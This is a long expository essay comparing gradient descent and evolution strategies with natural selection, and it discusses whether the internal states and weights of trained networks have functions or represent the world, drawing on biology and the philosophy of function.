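Gradient descent doesn't select among variants, but a process that does can follow the same path on average. Whitelam and colleagues show this for a single network. In their process, each step adds an independent random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every weight. The process always keeps the change if the loss L falls, and keeps it with probability exp(−βΔL) if the loss rises by ΔL. A larger β makes it less likely to keep a change that raises the loss.

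Let e be the list of random numbers. If they are small, ΔL is about e·∇L, and the probability of keeping an uphill change is about 1 − β(e·∇L). If the network kept every change, the average would be zero, because e and −e are equally likely. The test removes a fraction β(e·∇L) of the uphill changes, which are half of the total. The average change is therefore

−½β × average of e(e·∇L) = −(βσ²/2)∇L

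because the entries of e are independent and have variance σ². This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

The random part of each step can be much larger than the average step. With σ = 0.001 and β = 100, a weight whose gradient is 1 moves by 0.00005 per step on average, but its random movement is about 0.001. Random movements partly cancel over time while the average ones add up, so the trend exceeds the noise after about 400 steps. If selection keeps only changes that don't raise the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the gradient is.

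For populations, the corresponding result comes from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide evolutionary change into parts. Let w be an individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. Selection changes the average of a trait θ by the covariance of w and θ, which equals the variance of θ multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of w against θ. Suppose half of a population has θ = 1 and relative fitness 0.8, and the other half has θ = 3 and relative fitness 1.2. The variance is 1 and the slope is 0.2, so the average should rise by 0.2. Computing the new average directly confirms this, since it rises from 2 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

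As the population's spread shrinks, this slope becomes the gradient of fitness. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the result to many traits and writes the change in their averages as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is a force towards better performance, M is a matrix that rescales it, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. The table shows how different processes fit this form.

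| Process | Force f | Rescaling M |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | slope of fitness for each trait | covariances of the traits in the population |
| Gradient descent | downhill gradient | the learning rate, equal for every weight |
| Newton's method | downhill gradient | inverse of the Hessian |
| Adam | downhill gradient, with momentum in b | a separate scale for each weight |

Frank presents the law as a way of writing down change, not as an empirical hypothesis. Gradient descent fits the law, but so does Bayesian updating, so the fit doesn't show that gradient descent is selection.

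Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that such a classification doesn't identify a biological mechanism that would carry out a given algorithm. He also criticises Whitelam and colleagues for taking their acceptance rule from physics. He starts instead from a large asexual population whose genotypes follow a narrow bell curve with mean m and variance V. If the logarithm of fitness has slope g near m, selection multiplies the bell curve by a factor proportional to exp(g(θ − m)):

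exp(−(θ − m)²/2V) × exp(g(θ − m)) ∝ exp(−(θ − m − Vg)²/2V)

The result is a bell curve with the same width, shifted by Vg. If fitness equals exp(−L), this shift is a gradient descent step on L whose learning rate is the population's variance, V.

Mutations then add to the variance in every generation, so the learning rate would keep growing. To hold it constant, Grimmer follows only a randomly chosen part of the population. The resulting random shift in the mean is his version of genetic drift. He proves that stochastic gradient descent with exactly this noise added is a valid simulation of an asexual population. The same is true of Adam only after a change to its momentum term.

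Ordinary training doesn't add this noise. Even with it, the program would follow a population's average without containing individuals that live, die or reproduce, just as a program can calculate a forest's average height without containing trees. The equations justify only predictions about the average.

### One score for all the weights

Backpropagation calculates how the loss changes with each weight, whereas natural selection acts on each individual's overall fitness. An individual's other mutations can therefore limit how strongly selection favors a helpful one. Separating the effects of different mutations requires comparing many individuals.

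Evolution strategies, a family of training methods from the 1960s, make this cost measurable. A recent version works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the network and add random noise of size σ to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task. Subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Multiply each copy's noise (before scaling by σ) by its adjusted score, average the results over the copies, and move the original weights by α times this average.

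Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much of this step is useful when the score depends linearly on the weights. In a network with d weights, each copy's noise has one component, u, along the gradient and d − 1 components at right angles to it. Only u affects the score, so the adjusted score is about u. The average of u × u is 1, which means that the step moves a distance α along the gradient, however many copies there are. The other components have nothing to do with the score and average to zero in the long run, but with N copies they leave a sideways movement of length

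α√((d − 1)/N)

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as long as the useful one. Making the two equal in length would take about 7 billion copies per step. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes the same problem geometrically: almost every random change to a large model is nearly perpendicular to the direction that lowers the loss.

### Evolution strategies on language models

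In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights, although this calculation seems to rule out the method for such models. They used only 30 copies per step, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

One of their tasks was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning that use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models.

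| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The advantage isn't always so large. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a newer 4-billion-weight model on the same task. They got 75.1% with 100 steps of evolution strategies, 78.6% with 300, and 74.5% with GRPO.

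Qiu and colleagues did not explain why so few copies were enough, but suggested that fine-tuning may depend on far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. The formula for the sideways movement supports this idea, because sideways movement does harm only in directions where the loss is curved. If k directions have curvature h and the rest are flat, the sideways movement in one step raises the loss by about α²kh/(2N) on average, so the harm depends on k/N instead of d/N. Hoy and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that the fine-tuning loss is curved in relatively few dimensions.

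Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles. After the early part of training, nearly all 30 noisy copies in each step scored worse than the original network, but the original kept improving. With their settings, the noise added to each copy had a length of about 84, which barely varied between copies because the noise consisted of billions of random numbers. Curvature therefore lowered all the scores by a similar amount, and subtracting the average removed this shared drop. The remaining differences still indicated which directions were better.

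The averaged step was only about 7.6 long. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so this damage was about 120 times smaller for the averaged step than for a single copy. A method that kept only copies better than the original would have made almost no progress. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies, which improved the model, but less than averaging did.

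Evolution strategies differ from an asexual population in that the next network is a weighted average of all the copies and can be better than any of them. In an asexual population, each individual inherits its one parent's harmful mutations along with the helpful ones. The population's average may improve in the way Grimmer describes without any individual having the average genotype.

Most of the change in the weights in these experiments was unrelated to the task. Hoy and colleagues trained their model with an evolution strategy on four tasks in turn and compared the changes in its weights with those from GRPO. The evolution strategy's changes were 87 to 107 times longer than GRPO's and nearly perpendicular to them. There was no loss barrier on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights.

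Their theory treats the sideways movement as a random walk, whose length after T steps should be α√(dT/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the predicted length is 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured changes were 87.3 and 173.0. Someone who compared the model's weights before and after this training to find what it had learned would therefore see almost entirely noise.

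The noise can still affect behaviour on other tasks, because a direction that is flat for one task may not be flat for another. After all four tasks, accuracy on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

It is still uncertain how many copies a model needs. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) reports improvements with only two copies on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. With such rewards, dividing by the standard deviation made training with two copies collapse or get worse, so this step, rather than the number of copies, may have caused some earlier failures.

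In all these successes, gradient descent had already trained the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining a language model needs large populations. Qiu and colleagues therefore showed that random trials can adjust a capable model, but not that a few dozen trials per step could have produced one.

### Balanced and unbalanced weights

Mutation also affects which of several equivalent solutions a population reaches. None of these papers works through the two-weight network, but the calculation is short. Suppose mutations add independent random numbers, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, to both a and b. The product of the mutated weights still averages ab, but it now has variance s²(a² + b²) + s⁴. The average squared error is therefore

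(ab − 1)² + s²(a² + b²) + s⁴

The last term is constant. The middle term favours solutions with a small a² + b². This is why noise in the weights disturbed (10, 0.1) far more than (1, 1) in the earlier comparison.

If a population's centre moves down the gradient of half this average, a² − b² decays exponentially at rate 2s², whereas gradient descent with very small steps keeps it constant. From (2, 0.1), the population's centre first approaches the curve of solutions and then drifts along it until a and b are equal. With s = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, about 14% of the initial a² − b² is left after 1,000 steps. The centre eventually settles at a = b = 0.995, slightly below 1 because smaller weights also reduce the damage from mutations.

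The extra term has the same effect as weight decay with a coefficient of s². It is also the two-weight case of the penalty that Braun and colleagues derived for noise in the weights. A balanced network is therefore not evidence of selection, since weight decay or gradient noise could also have produced it.

Whether selection balances the weights depends on the kind of selection. The drift towards balance requires comparing the average scores of groups of mutants. The scheme of Whitelam and colleagues instead accepts or rejects one small change at a time to a single network, and a² − b² wanders at random with no trend towards zero.

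### Neutral genotypes and equivalent weights

Biologists call a mutation neutral if it doesn't affect fitness. Some neutral mutations don't affect the organism's body. For example, several three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same building block of a protein, so replacing one with another leaves the protein unchanged. Genotypes that differ only in this way resemble different weights that compute the same function. Other neutral mutations change the organism without changing how well it survives and reproduces. Genotypes that differ by one of these mutations resemble weights with the same loss but different outputs.

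Populations and gradient descent behave differently when alternatives have equal fitness. Grimmer illustrates this with a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and zero in the walls. Mutations spread a population through the corridors until some members find the exit, beyond which fitness is higher. A single lineage can also get out by random drift. Gradient descent would never leave its starting point in a corridor, because the gradient there is zero.

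Random batches don't make a network drift along a parameter symmetry either. A ReLU neuron's scale reflects its starting weights unless finite steps or weight decay push it towards balance. In a species, which of several neutral genotypes is present may instead reflect a long series of accidental mutations. Evolution strategies are closer to biology than gradient training is, because they also drift in flat directions.

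Neutral genotypes can still differ in how well they tolerate further mutations. Experiments with self-copying computer programs show that when mutations are frequent, a genotype whose mutants do fairly well can displace a fitter one whose mutants do badly. Biologists call this the "survival of the flattest". Grimmer reports that Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) compared it with the flat minima that machine learning researchers study. The drift from (10, 0.1) to balanced weights is a small example.

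Sexual reproduction adds a difficulty that gradient training doesn't have. Suppose one parent has the weights (2, 0.5) and the other (0.5, 2). Both return their input unchanged, but a child that inherits one weight from each parent might have (2, 2), which multiplies its input by 4, or (0.5, 0.5), which divides it by 4. If one of the two genotypes is more common, its carriers will more often mate with a compatible partner and have working offspring. Selection would then favour a shared convention, even though neither is better. Grimmer's model avoids this problem because his population is asexual. Separate training runs don't exchange weights, so nothing pushes them towards a common convention.

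### Genomes, learners and weights

Another objection is that the two processes change different things. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that comparisons between training and evolution often mix up two levels. Evolution changed the genes that build human brains and their reward systems, and each brain then learned from its own experience. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, so Pope compares it with learning during a lifetime.

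The mathematical correspondence still holds, because the Price equation applies to any varying quantity, whether a gene or a connection between neurons. But this difference affects what people can infer about training from evolution. For example, evolution never adjusted a human's learned beliefs one by one, so a mismatch between what people want and what helped their ancestors reproduce is weak evidence about gradient training, which adjusts every weight.

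The difference is also a matter of degree. Some animals are born with complex behaviour that needs little learning, so selection acts on their behaviour more directly. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. In that respect the weights resemble a genome, since both set up a system that then adapts to its circumstances.

*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) also places evolution at a higher level than training. It treats the algorithms that researchers publish each year as a population. The algorithms vary, for instance in whether they use tanh or ReLU neurons. New papers inherit features from earlier ones, and some features become more common while others disappear.

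In this comparison, the written description of an algorithm corresponds to a genome, and everything that turns it into a trained model corresponds to development. Kaznatcheev and Kording liken backpropagation to the way blood vessels grow towards tissue that signals a need for oxygen. Genes don't specify the position of every vessel, and the human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Similarly, researchers write the description of the algorithm but not the weights.

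Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that new ideas in deep learning don't seem random the way mutations are. They reply that random changes to genes can also have non-random effects on the body, because development adjusts other parts to fit. But this explains only how undirected changes can lead to orderly results. Researchers often choose a change because they expect it to work, so the variation is directed before any development takes place. Kaznatcheev and Kording also say that nobody has identified what plays the role of genes in deep learning.

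Even so, their comparison separates two questions about a trained network. Selection among published algorithms may help explain why it has ReLU neurons or attention heads, but we have to look at the training run to explain why one of its weights is 0.3 instead of −0.2.

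## Whether trained weights have functions, and whether their history is needed to read them

Ordinary training fails Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. It might still give parts of a network functions of the kind that organs have, because some philosophers think that natural selection is only one of several processes that create functions. Whether it does affects how we may describe a mechanism. Saying that certain weights are for copying names, rather than just that they copy names, implies that they can fail at it and seems to explain why the network has them.

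### The heart's beat and its sound

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but biologists call only the pumping a function. According to the selected-effects theory, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, while the sound did not help.

The main rival, Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, defines a part's function as whatever it now contributes to some ability of the whole system, regardless of its history. A part's causal role therefore depends on which ability the investigator wants to explain. For example, the heart's sound plays no role in circulation, but it helps a doctor detect a faulty valve.

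In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) lists three things a theory of function should do. It should separate functions, such as a nose's role in breathing, from lucky accidents, such as its holding up glasses. It should let a function help explain why the part exists, as when biologists say zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. And it should allow for malfunction, because a broken arm still has functions it can't perform. The selected-effects theory does all three by tying functions to the past.

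Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) repeats an example from Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose leaks a poisonous gas that knocks out anyone who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but that isn't its function. Under the selected-effects theory, the leak doesn't have this function because nothing selected it over an alternative.

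### Retention without reproduction

Selected-effects theorists have usually required that the selected things reproduce or be copied. Garson drops this requirement because synapses, the connections between neurons, compete but don't reproduce. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, over the next few months most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If they cover both eyes, the kitten keeps its usual share of neurons that respond to both, so disuse alone can't explain the first result. Neuroscientists concluded that active synapses drive out inactive ones.

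Garson therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. A synapse that outlasts its competitor in the kitten's brain has the function of carrying visual information, because carrying that information is why it survived.

The words "within a population" exclude some odd cases. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson argues that members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas one rock's chances don't depend on the others. To exclude rocks that grind against each other, he adds John Matthewson's condition that each member must interact with many others, not only its neighbours. He also denies that Hebb's rule creates new functions by itself. Under this rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron often activates another, even without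 competition.

Gradient descent looks at first like Hebb's rule, since it adjusts every weight and removes none. But all the weights in a network share one error, so whatever one part achieves leaves less for the others to do. Garson's definition can therefore apply in some cases, as a small calculation shows. Let a network have two separate paths, each a chain of three weights:

f(x) = (a₁b₁c₁ + a₂b₂c₂)x

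The task is to return the input, and training includes a little weight decay. If the three weights in the first path all equal w₁, and those in the second all equal w₂, then under gradient flow

dw₁/dt = w₁[(1 − p)w₁ − λ] and dw₂/dt = w₂[(1 − p)w₂ − λ]

where p = w₁³ + w₂³ and λ is the decay coefficient. With λ = 0.01, a path that starts at 0.2 and has no competitor grows until its weights are nearly 1. Next to a path that starts at 0.3, it reaches only about 0.36, because the larger path has by then removed most of the error. When the larger path settles, (1 − p)w₁ equals λ. The bracket for the smaller path is then λ(w₂/w₁ − 1), which is negative, so its weights shrink towards zero.

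One path thus survives and eliminates the other, as the kitten's active synapses do. By Garson's definition, the surviving path seems to have the function of passing the input on. But if each path has only two weights, the brackets become (1 − p) − λ for both, with p = w₁² + w₂². The paths grow and shrink in proportion, so neither eliminates the other. Whether training creates functions in this sense therefore depends on the architecture and the training method, and it may do so for some parts of a network but not others.

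Garson doesn't intend his theory for artefacts, and he says that failing to cover them wouldn't count against it. Other philosophers have applied selected-effects theories to neural networks, mostly to find out whether a network's internal states are about anything.

### From functions to contents

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things the words stand for. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

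Teleosemantics, a family of theories that Ruth Millikan and others developed for animals, holds that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If a pattern of brain activity helped frogs' ancestors eat because it signalled flies, it represents flies in frogs today. When a pellet triggers that activity and the frog snaps, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Teleosemantics can therefore explain mistakes that correlation alone can't, since the activity correlates with pellets too.

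Applied to language models, the argument has four premises:

1. A state represents a feature of the world if it has the function of carrying information about that feature.
2. States get such functions from selection, which includes some kinds of learning.
3. Training selects internal states that help to lower the loss.
4. Some of these states lower the loss because they carry information about the world.

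If all four are true, some internal states of language models represent the world.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend the third premise by describing training as artificial selection. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss. However, the network's activations, the temporary values it computes for a particular input, do the representing. The weights matter because they produce those activations.

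For the fourth premise they rely partly on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or rules. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that used the network's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This shows that the activations contain the information, but a probe could find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to indicate a different state for a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

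Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more detailed case in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised for journal publication in 2026). They argue that resemblance is not enough, because one can find some correspondence between almost any two sets of things. Language models, for example, arrange colour words in a way that resembles the relations among colours. They therefore set two further conditions, which the 2026 version takes from teleosemantics. A state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

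They argue that text supplies the first, since people who deal with the world produce it. The link is indirect, but so are many human links to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it because they learned of it from others.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this proximate function from ultimate functions, which a model fulfils by predicting tokens. Their strongest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the model to score well with that network. The truth of an answer depends on the world, so they argue that states that help produce true answers persist because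 of the information they carry about the world.

They are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. In a board game, tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move, so training may select states because they track it. They also conclude that adding images isn't enough. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, connects words to pictures, but nothing in its training obviously gave its states the function of representing things beyond the pictures. They note that none of this implies that a model understands what it writes.

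In their revised version, Coelho Mollo and Millière quote Grindrod's (2024) objection that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure and not the reason language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's states are about the world. This objection conflates what makes a model capable with what gives its states a function. A small change in training could matter for function without mattering much for capability. But the objection does point to a real gap, because if fine-tuning would have left a state alone whatever it carried information about, then it didn't retain that state for its information.

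### Facts and what raters believe

Human raters reward answers they believe to be true. If most of them think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that says so earns a higher score than one that denies it, so on this question training favours states that track the raters' opinion. On most questions opinion and fact agree, so the rewards are the same for states that track either one.

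*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for ICML 2026, reaches a similar conclusion on teleosemantic grounds. It holds that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and annotations. It adds that a system may be able to understand without states that represent the world.

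The strength of this objection depends on where the reward comes from. In the Countdown task described earlier, a program can check the arithmetic, and nobody's opinion affects the score. The objection is strongest for facts that raters can't easily check.

Examples from biology have the same ambiguity. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes frogs as representing flies, while Goldstein and Levinstein follow Karen Neander in saying that toads represent small, dark, moving objects. Where nearly all such objects are flies, both descriptions fit the same history of selection.

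Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to the whole approach. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the world directly selects for detectors that work. A language model's training selects for adequate language, and the model is connected to the world indirectly, through the raters. He concludes that no linguistic test can distinguish a grounded system from one that is merely very good with words.

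Part of Cojocariu's case rests on a different idea of grounding. He thinks organisms achieve grounding through experience, as when a cat tracks a mouse, and that words later become coordinated with it. Someone who doesn't accept that experience is necessary can reply with the uranium example. Cojocariu could answer that people who learn about uranium from books have already encountered many other things directly, which a text-only model hasn't.

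His point about second-hand selection applies less to robots. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that learn from images, bodily states and movements together. At least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states could have contents that match no human concept, since its training differs so much from human learning.

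### What the loss could not have selected

If two weight settings have the same loss, the loss can't have favoured one over the other because of how they differ, so the argument from selection is limited in which functions it can establish. This is an inference from the selected-effects definition and the symmetries described earlier, not an argument taken from these philosophers.

In the two-weight network, training from (2, 0.1) ended near (2.05, 0.49). Training moved the product ab towards 1 because that lowered the loss, so the pair may have the function of returning the input. But the loss would have been just as low at (0.49, 2.05), so the first weight doesn't have the function of doubling its input. Similarly, the loss of word2vec depends only on dot products of word and context vectors. These products may have the function of tracking how often words occur together, but a single coordinate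 of a word's vector has no such function.

The same limit applies in biology, where selection for a protein can't explain why its gene contains one of several equivalent DNA sequences and not another. The protein still has a function. In a network, functions would likewise belong to whatever equivalent weight settings have in common.

The harder cases are networks that have similar losses but compute different functions. Some of the BERT copies relied on shared words to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the training examples, checking for shared words usually gave the same answer as checking whether one sentence followed from the other. It is therefore unclear from the history of selection which of the two a mechanism is for.

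Some consistent features of trained networks may have no function. For example, Adam produces large coordinates in the residual stream, but a model can reach the same loss without them. They resemble the sound of a heart, which is a regular result of its beating but doesn't help explain why evolution kept hearts.

### Functions from use

Engineers make networks for a purpose, which suggests another source of functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defines two kinds:

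- A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict text.

One obstacle to assigning functions to a network's components is that nobody designs them. As the paper reports, Hurshman (2024) argues that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about those parts. The reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in the sea but knew nothing of these plates. On this account, the minerals still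 had the function of forming the plates, because that is how they served the builders' purpose.

Deployment functions allow for malfunction, which bare causal roles don't. The paper also claims they fit interpretability better than selected effects do, because researchers mostly want to know how components affect the tasks people currently use a model for.

The two accounts can conflict, as the BERT copies show. Suppose someone uses a copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it wrongly accepts a pair because the two sentences share words. If training kept a mechanism for responding to shared words, the mechanism has done what it was selected for but has failed at its deployment function. Its selected function helps explain the copy's answer, which counts as a mistake because of the deployment function.

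One difficulty with deployment functions is that they change with the user. If a developer deploys a chatbot to be harmless and a customer uses it to plan a crime, the component that makes it refuse serves the developer's purpose but obstructs the customer's. Another is that many networks researchers study, such as small models trained for experiments, have no use outside the research. It is also unclear, when two mechanisms can each do a job alone, whether both contribute to it.

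### A network that came about by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy behaves as he does but has no past. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case with two language models. One is trained normally. The other is never trained on any data, but its random initial weights happen to equal the first model's final weights.

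They conclude that the second model's states represent nothing. No causal history connects them to the world, and no selection has given them functions, so nothing makes some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this. The other theories give different answers:

| Theory | Trained model in use | Chance copy, unused | Chance copy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
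| Selected effects | has functions | none | none |
| Causal role | has roles | same roles | same roles |
| Deployment | has functions | none | same functions |

The table assumes that training counts as selection and that people use both models for the same purpose.

In a second case, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also been fine-tuned. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the first model has only the contents that pre-training can provide, so its states lack the content that the same states in the second model get from fine-tuning.

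On the selected-effects theory, two identical networks can differ in function because their histories differ. An interpretability researcher would find the same circuits in both, and deleting the same weights would have the same effects, so examining the weights could not reveal the difference. Garson says that ordinary intuitions against this result don't refute the theory, because it is best understood as a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", or as an analysis of how biologists use the word "function".

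In practice, nobody will come across such a copy of a large model. The guess-and-check networks described earlier are the nearest real case, and they are tiny.

### The case for watching training

Someone can reject every historical theory of function and still think that history is good evidence about how a network works. Naomi Saphra argues for studying training in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, where she compares explaining a finished model without its training to explaining organisms without evolution. A structure in the final network may be left over from an earlier stage of training or be a side effect of something else, and a researcher who studies only the finished network may invent a purpose for it.

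Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tested the value of such evidence in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They studied masked language models, which learn to fill in words hidden from a text. In these models, some attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They found that this pattern appears abruptly during training, along with a steep drop in the loss, and that grammatical abilities develop afterwards.

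The order of events suggests that the attention pattern helps the model learn grammar, but both could have a common cause. To test this, the researchers changed the training objective to discourage the pattern, and they concluded that the models need it to develop their grammatical abilities. However, when they suppressed it for only a short time, the resulting model improved. They attribute this to competition between this pattern and other useful ones during training.

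Suppressing the heads during training tests whether the model needed them in order to learn, while deleting them from a finished model tests whether it uses them now. A structure can pass either test and fail the other. One weakness of suppression is that a penalty on attention between related words may also interfere with other things those heads do.

Later research found mechanisms that appear during training and later disappear. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies small transformers that must infer a linear rule from examples in their input. When the training data contained an intermediate variety of rules, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, a general statistical method, and then specialised in the rules they had been trained on. Testing only the finished networks wouldn't reveal the earlier stage.

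### What history can add to the finished weights

The obvious reply to Saphra is that a network's architecture, weights and input determine its output, apart from tiny rounding differences. They also determine the effect of deleting any part of the network, so its history can't add any fact about its present behaviour that they don't already determine.

The same is true of further training, provided one also knows the data, the optimiser and any running averages it has stored. Suppose someone stops training the network with two three-weight paths when the smaller path's weights are near 0.36. That path supplies about 5% of the output and looks like a working part. Its history shows that the larger path is displacing it, but anyone who knows the weights and the training rule can calculate without that history that it will shrink.

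History helps most with large networks, because such calculations are easy for six weights and hard for billions. If a structure and an ability appear at the same training step, a researcher can guess that they are connected, then test this in the finished network by deleting or altering the structure. Knowing the training method can also prevent a mistaken reading. For example, someone who knows that a model was fine-tuned with an evolution strategy will expect most of the change in its weights to be noise.

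History is also needed for questions beyond a network's present behaviour, such as why it has a feature or whether another training run would produce it. Researchers answer these by examining the training or repeating it with something changed. For example, the weights (1, 1) in the two-weight network could result from small starting weights, weight decay or noisy training, and the two numbers don't show which. Elhage and colleagues retrained transformers to find the source of the large coordinates, which no inspection of the finished weights had explained.
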